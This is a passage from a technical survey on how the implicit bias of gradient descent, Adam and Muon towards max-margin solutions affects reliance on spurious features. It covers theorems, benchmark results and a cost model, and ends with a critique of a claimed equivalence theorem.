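At that point, the network still misclassifies almost every minority training example. It has not separated the data, so the failure does not result from the max-margin limit. The theorem also requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority's share of the data must approach zero as d grows.

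With a fixed minority share, the spurious feature may lose its lead. LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed a simplified model of a single hidden unit. Its spurious contribution to the output stops growing at

γ* = ln((1 − λ)/λ),

the log-odds that the spurious feature is right. The XOR weight keeps growing at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)γ* and eventually overtakes the spurious one. If the XOR weight starts at 0.001, the formula gives a crossing time of about 18 for a 10% minority and about 84 for a 1% minority, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The calculation ignores the effect of the XOR weight on the margins, and there is no proof yet for a whole network.

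In simulations with 100 dimensions, networks learned XOR when λ was large enough. They also retained the spurious feature, with some hidden units specialising in XOR and others in the spurious feature. Methods that retrain only the last layer can increase the weight of the XOR units once those exist, but if the original training stopped during the period that the theorem describes, these methods would have almost no XOR signal to use.

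### Ease of use and predictive power

Simplicity is only one reason a network may learn one feature before another. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it. They varied availability either by multiplying a feature by a constant or by hiding it behind random nonlinear layers.

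In their synthetic data, the core feature alone predicts the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut is at most that reliable. Since even the best possible classifier may use both features, they measured how much more a model relied on the shortcut than that classifier did. When the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the best classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut. Multiplying the shortcut by 64 was enough to make networks rely on it too much, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks.

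The shift also appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle whose colour represented the shortcut and a square whose colour represented the core feature. When the circle was larger than the square, a ResNet-18 over-relied on the circle's colour, even when it predicted the label less reliably than the square's. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which could be one reason networks use them.

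Linear models showed little of this bias, although the scale of a feature mattered a great deal in the whitening results. The results differ because the classes overlap here, and even the best classifier is only about 92% accurate when both features are 90% reliable. A linear model therefore has no max-margin solution, which would favour the larger feature, and rescaling a feature changes its final weight but not the predictions. Adding a hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce the bias. Hermann and colleagues also used several approximations to derive the bias from the neural tangent kernel of a wide two-layer ReLU network, and showed that it is absent in the linear case.

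Availability and predictivity are harder to separate once training has mixed them. Lim and colleagues estimated availability from a network's kernel instead of setting it in advance, and found that a shortcut's availability increased as its correlation with the label increased. On Waterbirds, they also constructed a shortcut that the network learnt later than the true label. Their measure did not detect this shortcut, so a low score does not rule out reliance on a spurious feature.

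## Changing the optimiser changes the margin

Most of the theory so far concerns gradient descent, which favours a large margin relative to the Euclidean norm of the weights. Many large networks are instead trained with Adam or Muon, which theory links to other norms. Because the norm determines which classifier has the largest margin, changing the optimiser could in principle change how much a model relies on a spurious feature.

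### One dataset, two largest margins

Steepest descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among steps of a given size, where a chosen norm measures the size. Under the Euclidean norm, that step follows the negative gradient. If the norm is the largest absolute value of any weight, a step of size 1 can change every weight by up to 1, so steepest descent changes every weight by exactly 1 in whichever direction lowers the loss, which is called sign descent. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. When the gradient changes slowly, this ratio is close to +1 or −1, so Adam behaves like sign descent. Under the spectral norm (a matrix's largest singular value), steepest descent is spectral gradient descent, which makes the gradient's non-zero singular values equal. Idealised Muon is spectral gradient descent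 with momentum.

Suppose every training example, multiplied by its label, has a core feature of 1 and a spurious feature of 2. The smallest weights that give a margin of 1 are (0.2, 0.4) under the Euclidean norm and (1/3, 1/3) under the largest-coordinate norm. The spurious feature contributes 0.8 of the margin under the Euclidean norm and 0.67 under the largest-coordinate norm. If the core feature is 2 and the spurious feature is 1, the Euclidean weights become (0.4, 0.2) and the largest-coordinate weights stay the same. The table gives the margins on test examples whose spurious feature has changed sign and size.

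| Training example (core, spurious) | Test example | Euclidean solution | Largest-coordinate solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, −0.8) | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| (2, 1) | (2, −3) | 0.20 | −0.33 |

In this example, a feature's contribution grows with the square of its size under the Euclidean norm, but only in proportion to its size under the largest-coordinate norm. The largest-coordinate solution is therefore safer than the Euclidean one when the spurious feature is larger, and riskier when the core feature is larger. Whitening has a similar limitation.

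The largest-coordinate norm has another disadvantage when there are many features, because using more of them doesn't increase the norm as long as no weight exceeds the current maximum. In the linear task of Puli and colleagues with 1,000 examples, 10,000 noise dimensions and a spurious feature of size 10, a classifier can fit every label from the noise alone with no weight above about 0.013. The largest-coordinate solution minimises the largest weight, so none of its weights can exceed that value. The core feature therefore contributes at most 0.013 to a margin of 1, and the spurious feature at most 0.13. This solution relies less on the spurious feature than the Euclidean one does, but its output on new data comes mostly from weights fitted to noise in the training data.

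### A theorem for smooth networks

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* extends the link between optimisers and norms from linear models to networks. It proves that if the weights settle on a direction in which every training example has a positive margin, that direction is a KKT point of the problem of minimising the optimiser's norm of the weights while keeping every margin at least 1. This norm is the largest absolute value of any weight for Adam and the largest spectral norm of any weight matrix for Muon.

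The theorem requires a homogeneous network whose output has a continuous gradient with respect to the weights, which excludes ReLU units but allows squared ReLU units. The learning rate must fall faster than t^(1/L − 1), where L is the degree of homogeneity, yet slowly enough for its sum over time to be infinite. For a two-layer network, that means faster than 1/√t. The theorem treats training as a continuous process on the full dataset and assumes that the weights stay away from zero. For Adam, it also requires a learning rate that never rises, a memory for squared gradients at least as long as the memory for gradients, and gradients that are non-zero in every coordinate for a short time at the start. It leaves out the small constant that normally keeps Adam from dividing by zero.

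One experiment trained two-layer networks to tell even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam and sign descent with momentum the largest margins under the largest-coordinate norm. ReLU networks showed the same pattern. The proof would cover them if their hidden units eventually stopped switching on and off for the training examples, but that condition appeared to fail in the experiment. These results compare margins, not accuracy on new digits, and the paper leaves open when the choice of optimiser can improve generalisation.

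### Adam's limit depends on the learning rate

The condition on the learning rate determines whether Adam keeps behaving like sign descent. If the learning rate is t^α, then as long as Adam takes sign-like steps, its weights grow like t^(α+1) and the margins like t^(L(α+1)). Gradients shrink exponentially with the margins, so their relative change per step is proportional to t^(L(α+1) − 1). This goes to zero only if α is below 1/L − 1. The gradient is then almost constant over the steps that dominate Adam's running averages, so the ratio of these averages tends to +1 or −1.

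Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, studied schedules that decay more slowly than their earlier theorem allows, including a constant learning rate.

| Exponent α of the learning rate | Example: L = 3 | Margin that Adam favours in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/L − 1 | Below −0.67 | Largest coordinate |
| From 1/L − 1 to 1/L − 1/2 | −0.67 to −0.17 | Largest coordinate, if the gradient's direction converges with no coordinate vanishing |
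| Above 1/L − 1/2 | Above −0.17 | A weighted Euclidean norm that depends on the run |

In the last case, the gradients shrink so fast that old gradients dominate the running average of squares. Adam's denominator becomes a fixed vector multiplied by a factor that shrinks over time. Adam therefore acts like gradient descent with a separate, fixed scale for each weight, which depends on the gradients from earlier in training. A constant learning rate falls into this case whenever L is above 2.

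Gronich and Vardi proved that in this case no single norm describes Adam's limits, even for a linear network with two inputs and one unit per layer. On a fixed dataset of two points, changing only the initial weights can move the limiting direction continuously across a region. For wider linear networks, they ruled out every nontrivial convex function of the weights, including every squared norm.

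Adam's limit also depends on its stability constant. Once the gradients are much smaller than this constant, Adam's denominator barely changes, and Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum. Most theory omits the constant because it is usually negligible over a real training run.

### Muon as people use it

A similar constant changes Muon's limit. Computing singular values exactly takes a lot of computation for large matrices, so practical Muon first divides the gradient by its Frobenius norm (the Euclidean norm of all its entries) plus a constant ε, usually 10⁻⁷. It then takes five Newton–Schulz steps, each of which applies a polynomial to push the singular values towards 1.

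*From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proved that with a fixed number of such steps and a fixed positive ε, Muon converges to the same Frobenius max-margin direction as gradient descent on separable data. Once the gradient G is much smaller than ε, the normalised gradient is about G/ε. The polynomial is almost linear near zero, so the update is a multiple of G plus an error of order ‖G‖². The sum of these errors is finite, so Muon's weights stay within a bounded distance of those gradient descent would reach. Both sets of weights grow without limit, so they converge to the same direction.

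Removing ε doesn't restore the spectral margin. When the features 1 and 2 from the first example are on the diagonal of a 2 × 2 matrix, the Frobenius solution gives the spurious feature twice the weight of the core feature, and the spectral solution gives them equal weights. With ε at zero and the standard five steps, the spurious feature gets 0.62 times the weight of the core feature, which matches neither solution. Wu and colleagues recovered the spectral margin by using a different polynomial and letting the number of steps grow with the logarithm of training time. Their formula gives 35 steps per update after 1,000 updates and 69 after a million.

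The Frobenius result covers full-batch training of linear classifiers and may describe a stage that real runs never reach. For logistic loss without momentum and inputs of length 1, its sufficient condition with the usual ε requires a learning rate below 10⁻⁹. The gradient also has to fall well below 10⁻⁷ before the update becomes linear. Still, the result shows that not every algorithm called Muon shares idealised Muon's bias towards the maximum spectral margin.

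### Small batches

Full-batch theory can also fail when each step uses only part of the data. Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, constructed a case where sign descent without momentum never separates two separable examples. In binary form, the examples multiplied by their labels are (1, −ε) and (−ε, 1), where ε is now any number between 0 and 1. The weights (1, 1) classify both correctly, and a full-batch step from zero moves in that direction. If each step uses one example, the steps are multiples of (1, −1) or (−1, 1), so the weights stay on the line through these two points. On that line, one example's margin is minus the other's, so the two are never both classified correctly.

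Momentum can repair this by averaging over batches. For linear classifiers with several classes, Li and colleagues proved convergence to a margin within

2(1 − β)m(m² − 1)R

of the largest possible, where β is the momentum parameter, m the number of batches per epoch and R a bound on the sum of the absolute values of an input's features. With ten batches per epoch, this guarantee is informative only if β is above about 0.999. The requirement is probably stricter than necessary, since β = 0.99 was enough in their synthetic experiment with ten batches. Variance reduction, which corrects each batch's gradient using a full gradient computed once per epoch, recovers the exact full-batch margin for any batch size.

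With batches of one example and no momentum, training with normalised or sign-based steps can converge to a different solution altogether. Li and colleagues studied data in which each class has its own direction and examples differ only in length. On such data, these methods reach a limit that depends on how many examples each class has but not on the examples' lengths. Frequencies can therefore affect the limit, whereas in the analysis of Nagarajan and colleagues they affect only the path to the max-margin solution. Ordinary SGD with small enough steps still converges to the Euclidean max-margin direction.

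### Adam and SGD on spurious features

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared the two optimisers' accuracy when spurious correlations change. Its theory uses three Gaussian clusters in the plane, with a negative cluster on the left and two positive ones on the right, one above the other. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the negative cluster and uses both coordinates.

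The analysis uses a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights and unlimited data. If a hidden unit has a positive output weight and points to the right and slightly upwards, the two positive clusters push it in opposite vertical directions, leaving only a small upward push. Gradient descent therefore takes a small vertical step, and its much larger horizontal steps turn the unit towards the horizontal axis. Sign descent takes equal steps in both coordinates, so the unit ends up on the diagonal. Units that start out pointing downwards end up on the other diagonal. Gradient descent produces a straight boundary, while sign descent produces a bent one. In a simplified version without noise in the clusters, Adam with long memory also produced a more bent boundary than gradient descent.

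Vasudeva and colleagues call the features behind the bent boundary richer. The benefit on these clusters was small, 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points of test accuracy. The gap was much wider on MNIST digits with a coloured patch that indicated the label in training. When the researchers swapped the colours at test time, a two-layer network trained with Adam scored 86%, compared with 66.6% for SGD.

The table gives their results on six benchmarks as percentages, with standard deviations. The joined images pair digits with photographs of cars or trucks, as in the experiments of Shah and colleagues, but the digit agrees with the label only 95% of the time. In the Boolean task, the core feature is a function of eight bits, and the spurious feature is a single bit with a correlation strength of 0.9.

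| Benchmark | Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 72.0 ± 0.9 | 73.4 ± 2.6 |
| CelebA | Worst group | 67.6 ± 3.1 | 68.2 ± 2.7 |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 54.4 ± 1.6 | 67.2 ± 1.9 |
| CivilComments | Worst group | 43.7 ± 4.2 | 69.6 ± 2.2 |
| Joined images | Worst group | 0.8 ± 0.4 | 14.2 ± 3.2 |
| Boolean features | Test accuracy | 89.6 ± 1.9 | 97.9 ± 0.7 |

The differences on Waterbirds and CelebA are within the variation between runs. Those on the two text datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI, are large but hard to interpret because of how the optimisers were tuned. On each of the four standard benchmarks, Vasudeva and colleagues used one learning rate for SGD and tried two for Adam. Puli and colleagues showed on CelebA that worst-group accuracy can depend strongly on such settings. On CivilComments, SGD's average accuracy over the groups was also almost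 11 points lower, so it may simply have trained poorly. MultiNLI is better evidence because the averages differed by less than two points.

On the joined images, both optimisers produced classifiers that did far worse than chance on the worst group. They differed more clearly after the researchers retrained the last layer on data with balanced groups, which raised worst-group accuracy to 71.0% for SGD and 84.7% for Adam. The hidden layers trained with Adam therefore contained more usable information about the photographs, although the original last layer made little use of it. The learning rates differed here too, and the paper reports no search over them.

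The Boolean task is the best controlled of the six, because Vasudeva and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both optimisers. They compared networks at the lowest training loss that both reached. Adam's advantage ranged from 1.7 points with one common initialisation scheme to 8.3 with the one in the table. Both networks learned the spurious bit early, but the network trained with Adam largely lost it while learning the core function, whereas the one trained with SGD retained it.

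### Row normalisation

Comparing the classifiers that different optimisers approach can isolate the effect of the norm more cleanly. A linear classifier with several classes has one row of weights per class. Row normalisation divides each row of the gradient by its length before the step, and its norm is the length of the longest row of weights. Kim, Song and Yun (2026), in *From Geometry to Generalization*, compared the classifiers that row normalisation, Adam and idealised Muon approach in full-batch training. Each of these classifiers has the smallest weights, measured in its optimiser's norm, that keep every training margin at least 1.

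In the main model of Kim and colleagues, the class means are random vectors in d dimensions, examples scatter around them equally in all directions, and the number of classes grows in proportion to d. They proved that for large enough d, row normalisation very probably gives higher accuracy on new data than Adam or Muon. Row normalisation's weights for each class point along the class mean, which is the best direction for this kind of noise. Adam's weights keep only the signs of the mean's coordinates, so they point about 37 degrees away from it on average. Muon makes the singular values of the matrix of class means equal, which also distorts the directions.

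By a rough calculation from these directions, with 200 dimensions and test noise four times the spread of the means, the chance of preferring one particular wrong class is 0.6% for row normalisation and 2.3% for Adam. The errors of all three methods approach zero as d grows, but those of Adam and Muon become exponentially larger relative to that of row normalisation.

Kim and colleagues found that Adam can do better than row normalisation when the class means and the test noise both vary along the coordinate axes, with sufficiently similar variances. The best classifier then gives less weight to high-variance coordinates, and Adam moves the weights in that direction by keeping only the signs of the means. Applying the same random rotation to the means and the noise makes row normalisation better again. The rotation changes only how the task aligns with the coordinates, but Adam's norm depends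 on those coordinates.

### The norm or the optimiser

The comparison by Kim and colleagues shows that the norm can affect accuracy among classifiers that all fit the training data. But its test examples come from the same class means as the training examples, and the data contain no spurious feature, so it doesn't establish which norm gives better OOD accuracy when a correlation from training no longer holds.

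Vasudeva and colleagues use benchmarks that contain spurious features, but their explanation does not rely on margins. Their main theorems replace the logistic loss with a linear one, which gives every example the same weight throughout training, so the examples nearest the boundary never dominate. The Gaussian clusters also overlap, so there is no positive margin to maximise. They point out that if the clusters are made separable, the straight and bent boundaries both correspond to KKT points under the Euclidean norm and under the largest-coordinate norm. The existing theorems for networks therefore cannot explain why one optimiser finds the straight boundary and the other finds the bent one.

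Their experiments show at most an effect of the optimiser, and the size of that effect is uncertain wherever the tuning was unequal. They do not isolate the effect of the norm, because Adam and SGD differ in their paths through training as well as in the solutions they converge to, and the Boolean networks differed in what they retained during training. A direct test of the norm would solve the maximum-margin problem exactly for each norm on the same data, including a spurious feature, and compare accuracy after that feature's correlation with the label changes. In the two-feature example, the result depends on whether the core or the spurious feature is larger.

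## What the cases share and whether one account explains them

In the two-feature example, the Euclidean solution relied most on the larger feature, because a larger feature needs less weight to give the same margin. Similar comparisons in most of the earlier cases suggest a single account. Gradient descent tends towards the smallest-norm weights that give every training example the required margin, so it favours the features that need the least weight norm to supply that margin. On this account, the max-margin bias helps when these features still predict the label at test time and hurts when they don't.

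Parts of this account are already in the literature. The geometric skew of Nagarajan and colleagues is a gap between two norms. Puli and colleagues write that several known implicit biases favour a shortcut whenever using it lowers the loss within a fixed limit on the norm.

### The cost of exceptions

A small model, meant only as an illustration and not taken from any of the papers, makes the account precise. Each example is multiplied by its label, which gives every example a core value of a. The spurious value is B for majority examples and −B for the k minority examples. Each minority example also has a noise vector of length r, in a direction that no other example shares. The model omits noise from the majority examples, so their margins come from the two features alone.

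Let s be the spurious feature's contribution to a majority margin. The smallest weights give majority examples a margin of exactly 1, so the core feature contributes 1 − s. On a minority example the two features together give 1 − 2s, and the noise has to supply the missing 2s. A contribution of c from a feature of size a takes a weight of c/a, so the squared norm of all the weights is

(1 − s)²/a² + s²/B² + k(2s)²/r².

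Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − s)/a² = s(1/B² + 4k/r²), and therefore

s = (1/a²) / (1/a² + 1/B² + 4k/r²).

If the core feature supplies the whole margin, the squared norm is 1/a². If the spurious feature supplies the margin and the noise corrects the exceptions, the squared norm is 1/B² + 4k/r². The max-margin classifier combines both methods, in inverse proportion to their squared norms. Let s be the spurious feature's share of the margin. A new minority example has its noise in a direction where the classifier has no weight, so its margin is 1 − 2s, and the classifier gets it wrong when s is above one half. The table uses a = 1 and r² = 400, so the squared norm for the core feature alone is always 1.

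| Spurious scale, B | Minority examples, k | Cost of spurious feature plus noise | s | Margin of a new minority example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.11 | 0.90 | −0.80 |
| 10 | 99 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 200 | 2.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4.10 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

With B = 10, almost all of the weight norm needed to use the spurious feature comes from memorising the exceptions, and the classifier switches to the core feature at 99 exceptions. With B = 0.5, the spurious feature requires a large norm even without exceptions. The classifier can memorise ten exceptions, but they make little difference. Without noise (r = 0), s is zero, as on the four-point dataset.

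The formula omits the size of the majority because the model leaves out majority noise. If 900 majority examples had private noise of the same length, the switch would come at 89 exceptions instead of 99. A more serious simplification is the assumption that noise vectors do not overlap, since real ones do. For the linear task of Puli and colleagues with 100 exceptions among 1,000 examples, the formula gives s = 0.95 in 10,000 dimensions, 0.71 in 1,000 and 0.43 in 300. The earlier, more exact calculation gave the spurious feature 0.95, 0.59 and 0.08 of the two features' joint contribution. The formula is therefore reliable only when dimensions far outnumber examples.

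Both calculations predict that the max-margin classifier does better than chance on the minority in 300 dimensions. The trained model did worse than chance, but it was still far from the max-margin classifier, so its failure does not contradict the account.

The closest published result is a theorem in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) about a linear classifier with a vanishing penalty on its weights. The inputs have a core feature, a spurious feature multiplied by γ, and d noise dimensions with standard deviation σ. As the number of examples n grows, the classifier relies only on the core feature if the noise is negligible. With noise, it follows the spurious feature on almost every new example, provided that d is much larger than log n and γ is much larger than σ√(d/m), where m is the size of the majority. The condition on γ means that using the spurious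 feature requires a much smaller squared weight norm, about 1/γ², than memorising the majority from noise, which requires about m/(σ²d).

Their condition on d looks too weak for the max-margin classifier. If the minority is a fixed share of the data, k grows with n, and memorising the exceptions eventually requires a larger weight norm than using the core feature, unless the noise grows too. The linear task of Puli and colleagues has 1,000 examples and 200 dimensions, so d is far larger than log n, which is about 7, yet the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature. The difference may arise because the penalty in the theorem shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

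### The same training data with opposite results

The formula for s depends only on the training data, but a large s can be good or bad for the same training data. Suppose the feature of size 10 is the shape of an animal, and the ten exceptions are photographs with the wrong label. The feature of size 1 is a mark that annotators left on each photograph, which always matches the label they chose. On new photographs the marks are random, but the classifier with s = 0.90 is still always right because the shape outweighs the mark. With 200 wrong labels, s falls to 0.33 and the mark outweighs the shape.

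A model that relies on a spurious feature and memorises the exceptions is doing the same thing as in benign overfitting, where it relies on a feature that generalises and memorises the mislabelled examples. Memorising the exceptions does little harm if they are labelling mistakes, but a lot if they are the only evidence against a spurious feature.

The first half of the account is therefore more informative than the second. An experiment could refute the claim that gradient descent favours features that separate the training data with small weights. But it is close to true by definition that this bias helps when those features persist, since any classifier does well if the features it uses keep working. We can't tell from the training data whether they will.

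### The nine cases

| Case | Cheapest way to separate the training data | Still predictive at test time? | Prediction | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution, some wrong labels | Shared signal, with noise for the wrong labels | Yes | Helps if the signal is strong | High accuracy with a strong signal and enough dimensions |
| Covariate shift | High-variance directions | Yes, if they contain the signal | Helps | Accuracy rose when variance moved towards the signal; squared error could rise too |
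| Four points | Core feature | Yes | Helps | Correct in the limit; *not covered:* very slow convergence |
| Coloured digits | Colour, with the digit's shape for the exceptions | No | Hurts | Accuracy fell as the correlation grew |
| Larger spurious feature with noise | Core feature in few dimensions, spurious feature in many | Only the core feature | Hurts in many dimensions | True of the max-margin classifier; *not covered:* failed run in 300 dimensions |
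| Losses that favour equal margins | *Not covered:* the loss penalises large margins | – | None | Worst-group accuracy rose on three benchmarks |
| Large models on Waterbirds and CelebA | Background or gender, with noise for the minority | No | Reweighting stops working | It did; *not covered:* harm from a spurious feature that carries information |
| Whitened probes | High-variance directions, before whitening | Apparently not on Waterbirds | Whitening helps there | Gain of 13.5 points on Waterbirds, none clear on MultiNLI |
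| Two-layer networks | A few hidden units shared by many clusters | Yes, except under attack | Accurate but fragile | True for clusters; *not covered:* networks short of the largest margin |
| Other optimisers | Depends on the norm | Depends on which feature is larger | No general ranking | Adam did better on some tasks, but no experiment isolated the norm |

(The four points and the coloured digits count as one case, because they come from the same analysis.)

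The agreement between this account and the cases is weaker evidence than it looks. In the linear tasks, the max-margin classifier is by definition the one with the smallest norm, so explaining the results by norm amounts to restating the problem and solving it. On photographs, the results were known before anyone worked out which features a classifier could use with little norm. No experiment on Waterbirds has measured how much norm the background takes compared with the bird and then used that to predict the worst-group accuracy in advance.

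The relevant norm also depends on the optimiser, as Braun and colleagues show. They illustrate their two arrangements of noise with images in which one pixel has changed, either anywhere in the image (dispersed) or always in the same column (collapsed). Adding weight in a separate singular direction does not increase the spectral norm unless that weight exceeds the largest one already there. Dispersed noise of strength 125 can therefore give each of 100 examples a margin of about 125 with no larger a norm than one example would need. With collapsed noise, all the examples share one direction, which leaves a margin of about 12.5 for each.

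The signal is then worth using only in the collapsed case, where the leading-order formula of Braun and colleagues gives it a final strength of 1, the largest possible value. In the Euclidean model, the length r of a noise vector is enough to calculate the penalty for using it, but this is not true for every optimiser.

### Four kinds of failure outside the account

**Unfinished training.** The formula does not include training time, and copying majority examples leaves s unchanged, yet networks trained on such copies were less robust in the experiments of Nagarajan and colleagues. The path of training may also matter for a remedy, Bayat and colleagues' memorization-aware training. It corrects the logits using predictions on held-out data, and a fixed logit correction does not change the max-margin limit. With group labels for validation, the method still raised worst-group accuracy from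 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA. Those runs stopped early, at the best worst-group validation accuracy, and their training loss included a weight penalty, so the limit has little bearing on them.

When there are more examples than dimensions, the norm of the weights does not affect which solution minimises squared loss, so the account does not explain the reliance on spurious features that Lim and colleagues found in that setting. But the account extends to squared loss if the model can fit every label exactly. In the cost model, all the training margins equal 1, so the max-margin classifier is also the minimum-norm interpolator, which gradient descent on squared loss reaches when it starts from zero.

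The spurious feature in the synthetic data of Sagawa and colleagues carries real information, and Puli and colleagues point out that the same is true in the data of Wald and colleagues. The weight norm needed to use a feature still affects how much a classifier relies on it, but a method without a bias towards large margins would also use the spurious feature. In the settings of Wald and colleagues, no learning rule that separates the data with enough margin is robust, so reducing the norm needed to use another feature would not solve the problem.

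Knowing which network has the largest margin does not predict the outcome if gradient descent stops at a different one, as it does when Lyu and colleagues add three points to the data.

### What rival accounts predict

The cost model also shows whether other accounts could replace this one. The next table lists what each account implies about the classifier before anyone has seen the test data, assuming 1,000 training examples with balanced classes. The cost account gets all three settings right by construction, so the table tests only the others.

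| Account | B = 10, k = 10 | B = 10, k = 200 | B = 0.5, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Result on new minority examples* | *Wrong* | *Right* | *Right* |
| Geometric skew (ratio of norms) | Strong skew, 0.16 | Weaker skew, 0.58 | No guarantee, B too small |
| Uniform margins | All margins equal 1 | All margins equal 1 | All margins equal 1 |
| Covariance spectrum | Favours the spurious feature | Favours the spurious feature | Favours the core feature |
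| Sparsity | Core feature alone | Core feature alone | Core feature alone |
| Correlation strength | 99 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 99 to 1 |

The geometric skew comes closest, since it is the same comparison of norms, although it does not explain where the norms come from. Anyone with group labels can calculate it from the training data. Nagarajan and colleagues would still reject the norm-based account as a complete explanation. They conclude that "there is no one unique mechanism by which classifiers fail under spurious correlations", and they ask whether any single remedy could be enough. Their statistical skew supports this conclusion, because it makes classifiers rely on a spurious feature even when the solution that uses the core feature has the smallest norm.

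On the uniform-margins account, a difference in margins between groups in the training data is a warning sign that the classifier may fail. In the linear run of Puli and colleagues, the majority group had lower training loss and therefore larger margins. The sign disappears when the classifier can use noise to make up every shortfall in margin, as in the cost model, where all margins are equal whether the classifier fails or succeeds.

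Puli and colleagues also derive a prediction for ordinary validation data. If the core feature always predicts the label and the spurious one does not, only a model that relies more on the core feature can reach the highest validation accuracy. With ten exceptions in 1,000 examples, the failing classifier would score 99% and a correct one 100%, so a large enough validation set would distinguish them without group labels. On data like the blurred photographs, this test would favour the wrong model, because the most accurate model there relies on the background.

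The covariance spectrum requires the least information, since feature variances do not depend on the labels. But variance alone does not determine how many exceptions a classifier would have to memorise, which is why the account gives the wrong prediction for k = 200 in the table. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy assumes high-variance features are spurious, and their MultiNLI result casts doubt on this.

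In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) propose a different principle, which is to favour rules that depend on few features. Suppose the true rule uses at most q of N features, and let V measure how complex the rules can be on any q features. They proved that about (V + q log N)/ε training examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, to bound the error of every rule that uses at most q features and fits those examples. With high probability, all such rules have an error of at most ε on any test distribution that matches the training distribution on the features that the learned and true rules use, however the other features change. The theorem makes precise the idea that a classifier generalises if the features it uses persist.

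Sparsity does not predict what gradient descent will learn. In the cost model, s is above zero whenever there is noise to memorise, so the max-margin classifier uses every available feature and the guarantee for sparse rules does not cover it. Sparsity also depends on the choice of coordinates. To avoid this dependence, Aaronson and colleagues extend the result to rules that depend on a few directions in the input space. Every linear classifier depends on a single direction, that of its weight vector, so this version of sparsity does not distinguish a classifier that uses the core feature from one that uses the spurious feature.

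### A claim that different biases are equivalent

The broader proposal in the last row of the table, *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?* (Mehta, November 2025), treats spurious correlations, class imbalance and unfairness as versions of one problem. It measures bias by the conditional mutual information I(Ŷ; A | Y), which is how much a model's prediction Ŷ reveals about an attribute A, such as the background, when the label Y is already known. Under its main theorem, if this measure differs by at most ε between two problems, worst-group accuracy differs by at most order √ε/η, where η measures how much the inputs overlap. The paper discusses the max-margin bias only as background.

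The theorem is false as stated. A counterexample starts with a classifier that is always right on one dataset. A second dataset replaces half of the inputs in each class with inputs that the classifier gets wrong. In both datasets, the attribute is a coin flip. The predictions therefore contain no information about the attribute, so ε is zero, and the overlap of one half is well above the paper's usual threshold of 0.2. The theorem implies that worst-group accuracy is the same on both datasets, but it is 100% on the first and 50% on the second. The proof goes wrong in its first step, which uses Fano's inequality as an upper bound on the error when it is actually a lower bound.

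For balanced classes, a corollary equates a spurious correlation of strength α with a group imbalance of (1 + α)/(1 − α) to 1. If the background matches the label 90% of the time in each class, α is 0.8 and the ratio is 9 to 1, the odds of a match. This ratio describes the make-up of the training set and does not determine accuracy. In the cost model, changing B from 10 to 0.5 leaves the ratio at 99 to 1 but makes the classifier right on the minority instead of wrong.

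Mehta reports that predicted and observed differences in worst-group accuracy agreed to within one percentage point for six pairs of datasets. The paper's own tables cast doubt on this:

- For CelebA and CivilComments, the reported difference is 5.1 points. The accuracies in the main results differ by 10.1 points for ERM and by 11.7 for each of the other three methods.
- For CelebA and Adult, a dataset about income, the reported difference is 3.7 points, but the ERM results differ by 24.
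- One pair includes ImageNet-LT, which is not among the six datasets that the paper lists.
- Another pair matches coloured digits at α = 0.95 with an imbalance of 10 to 1, although the formula gives 39 to 1.
- The predicted differences are 22 to 23 points per unit of difference in bias for every pair. That is a straight line, whereas the theorem has a square root, unless differences in overlap happened to cancel it.

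The measure would also be of little use before testing. A model that fits every training label makes the same prediction for all training examples with the same label, so its measured bias on the training data is zero, however much it relies on the background. Detecting the bias requires held-out data with labels for the attribute, and anyone who has that data could measure worst-group accuracy directly.

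### Language models and data seen once

A language model learns to predict the next token, usually in about one pass over its training data. The same context can precede different tokens, so no model can predict all of them correctly. Suppose one word follows a phrase 70% of the time and another 30%. The loss is lowest when the model's outputs for the two words differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This difference is finite, and the examples with the rarer word have negative margins. Such data have no max-margin classifier, so the cost account does not apply to this kind of training.

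Some contexts determine the next token, so the data are partly separable. But the theory for partly separable data also describes a limit, and one pass over the data is unlikely to come close to it.

*Position* (2026), a paper on research methods, proposes tracking two measurements in a complex model after its training error reaches zero. The normalised margin in the features of the last hidden layer should keep rising, and the direction of the classifier should approach that of a support vector machine. Pretraining a language model never reaches zero training error, but for a classifier fine-tuned on a small labelled dataset, these measurements could show whether a failure occurred near the max-margin solution or long before it.

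Seeing each example once also removes most of the benefit of memorising it. In the cost model, the classifier can use the noise to get the ten exceptions right because the same ten examples return at every step. If each minority example were new, the classifier with s = 0.90 would give it a margin of −0.80 and a loss of 1.17, compared with a loss of 0.31 for a new majority example. The gradient would keep pushing against the spurious feature. Training on fresh data should therefore be less prone to this kind of failure, except where passages recur in the text. None of the experiments above tests this during pretraining.

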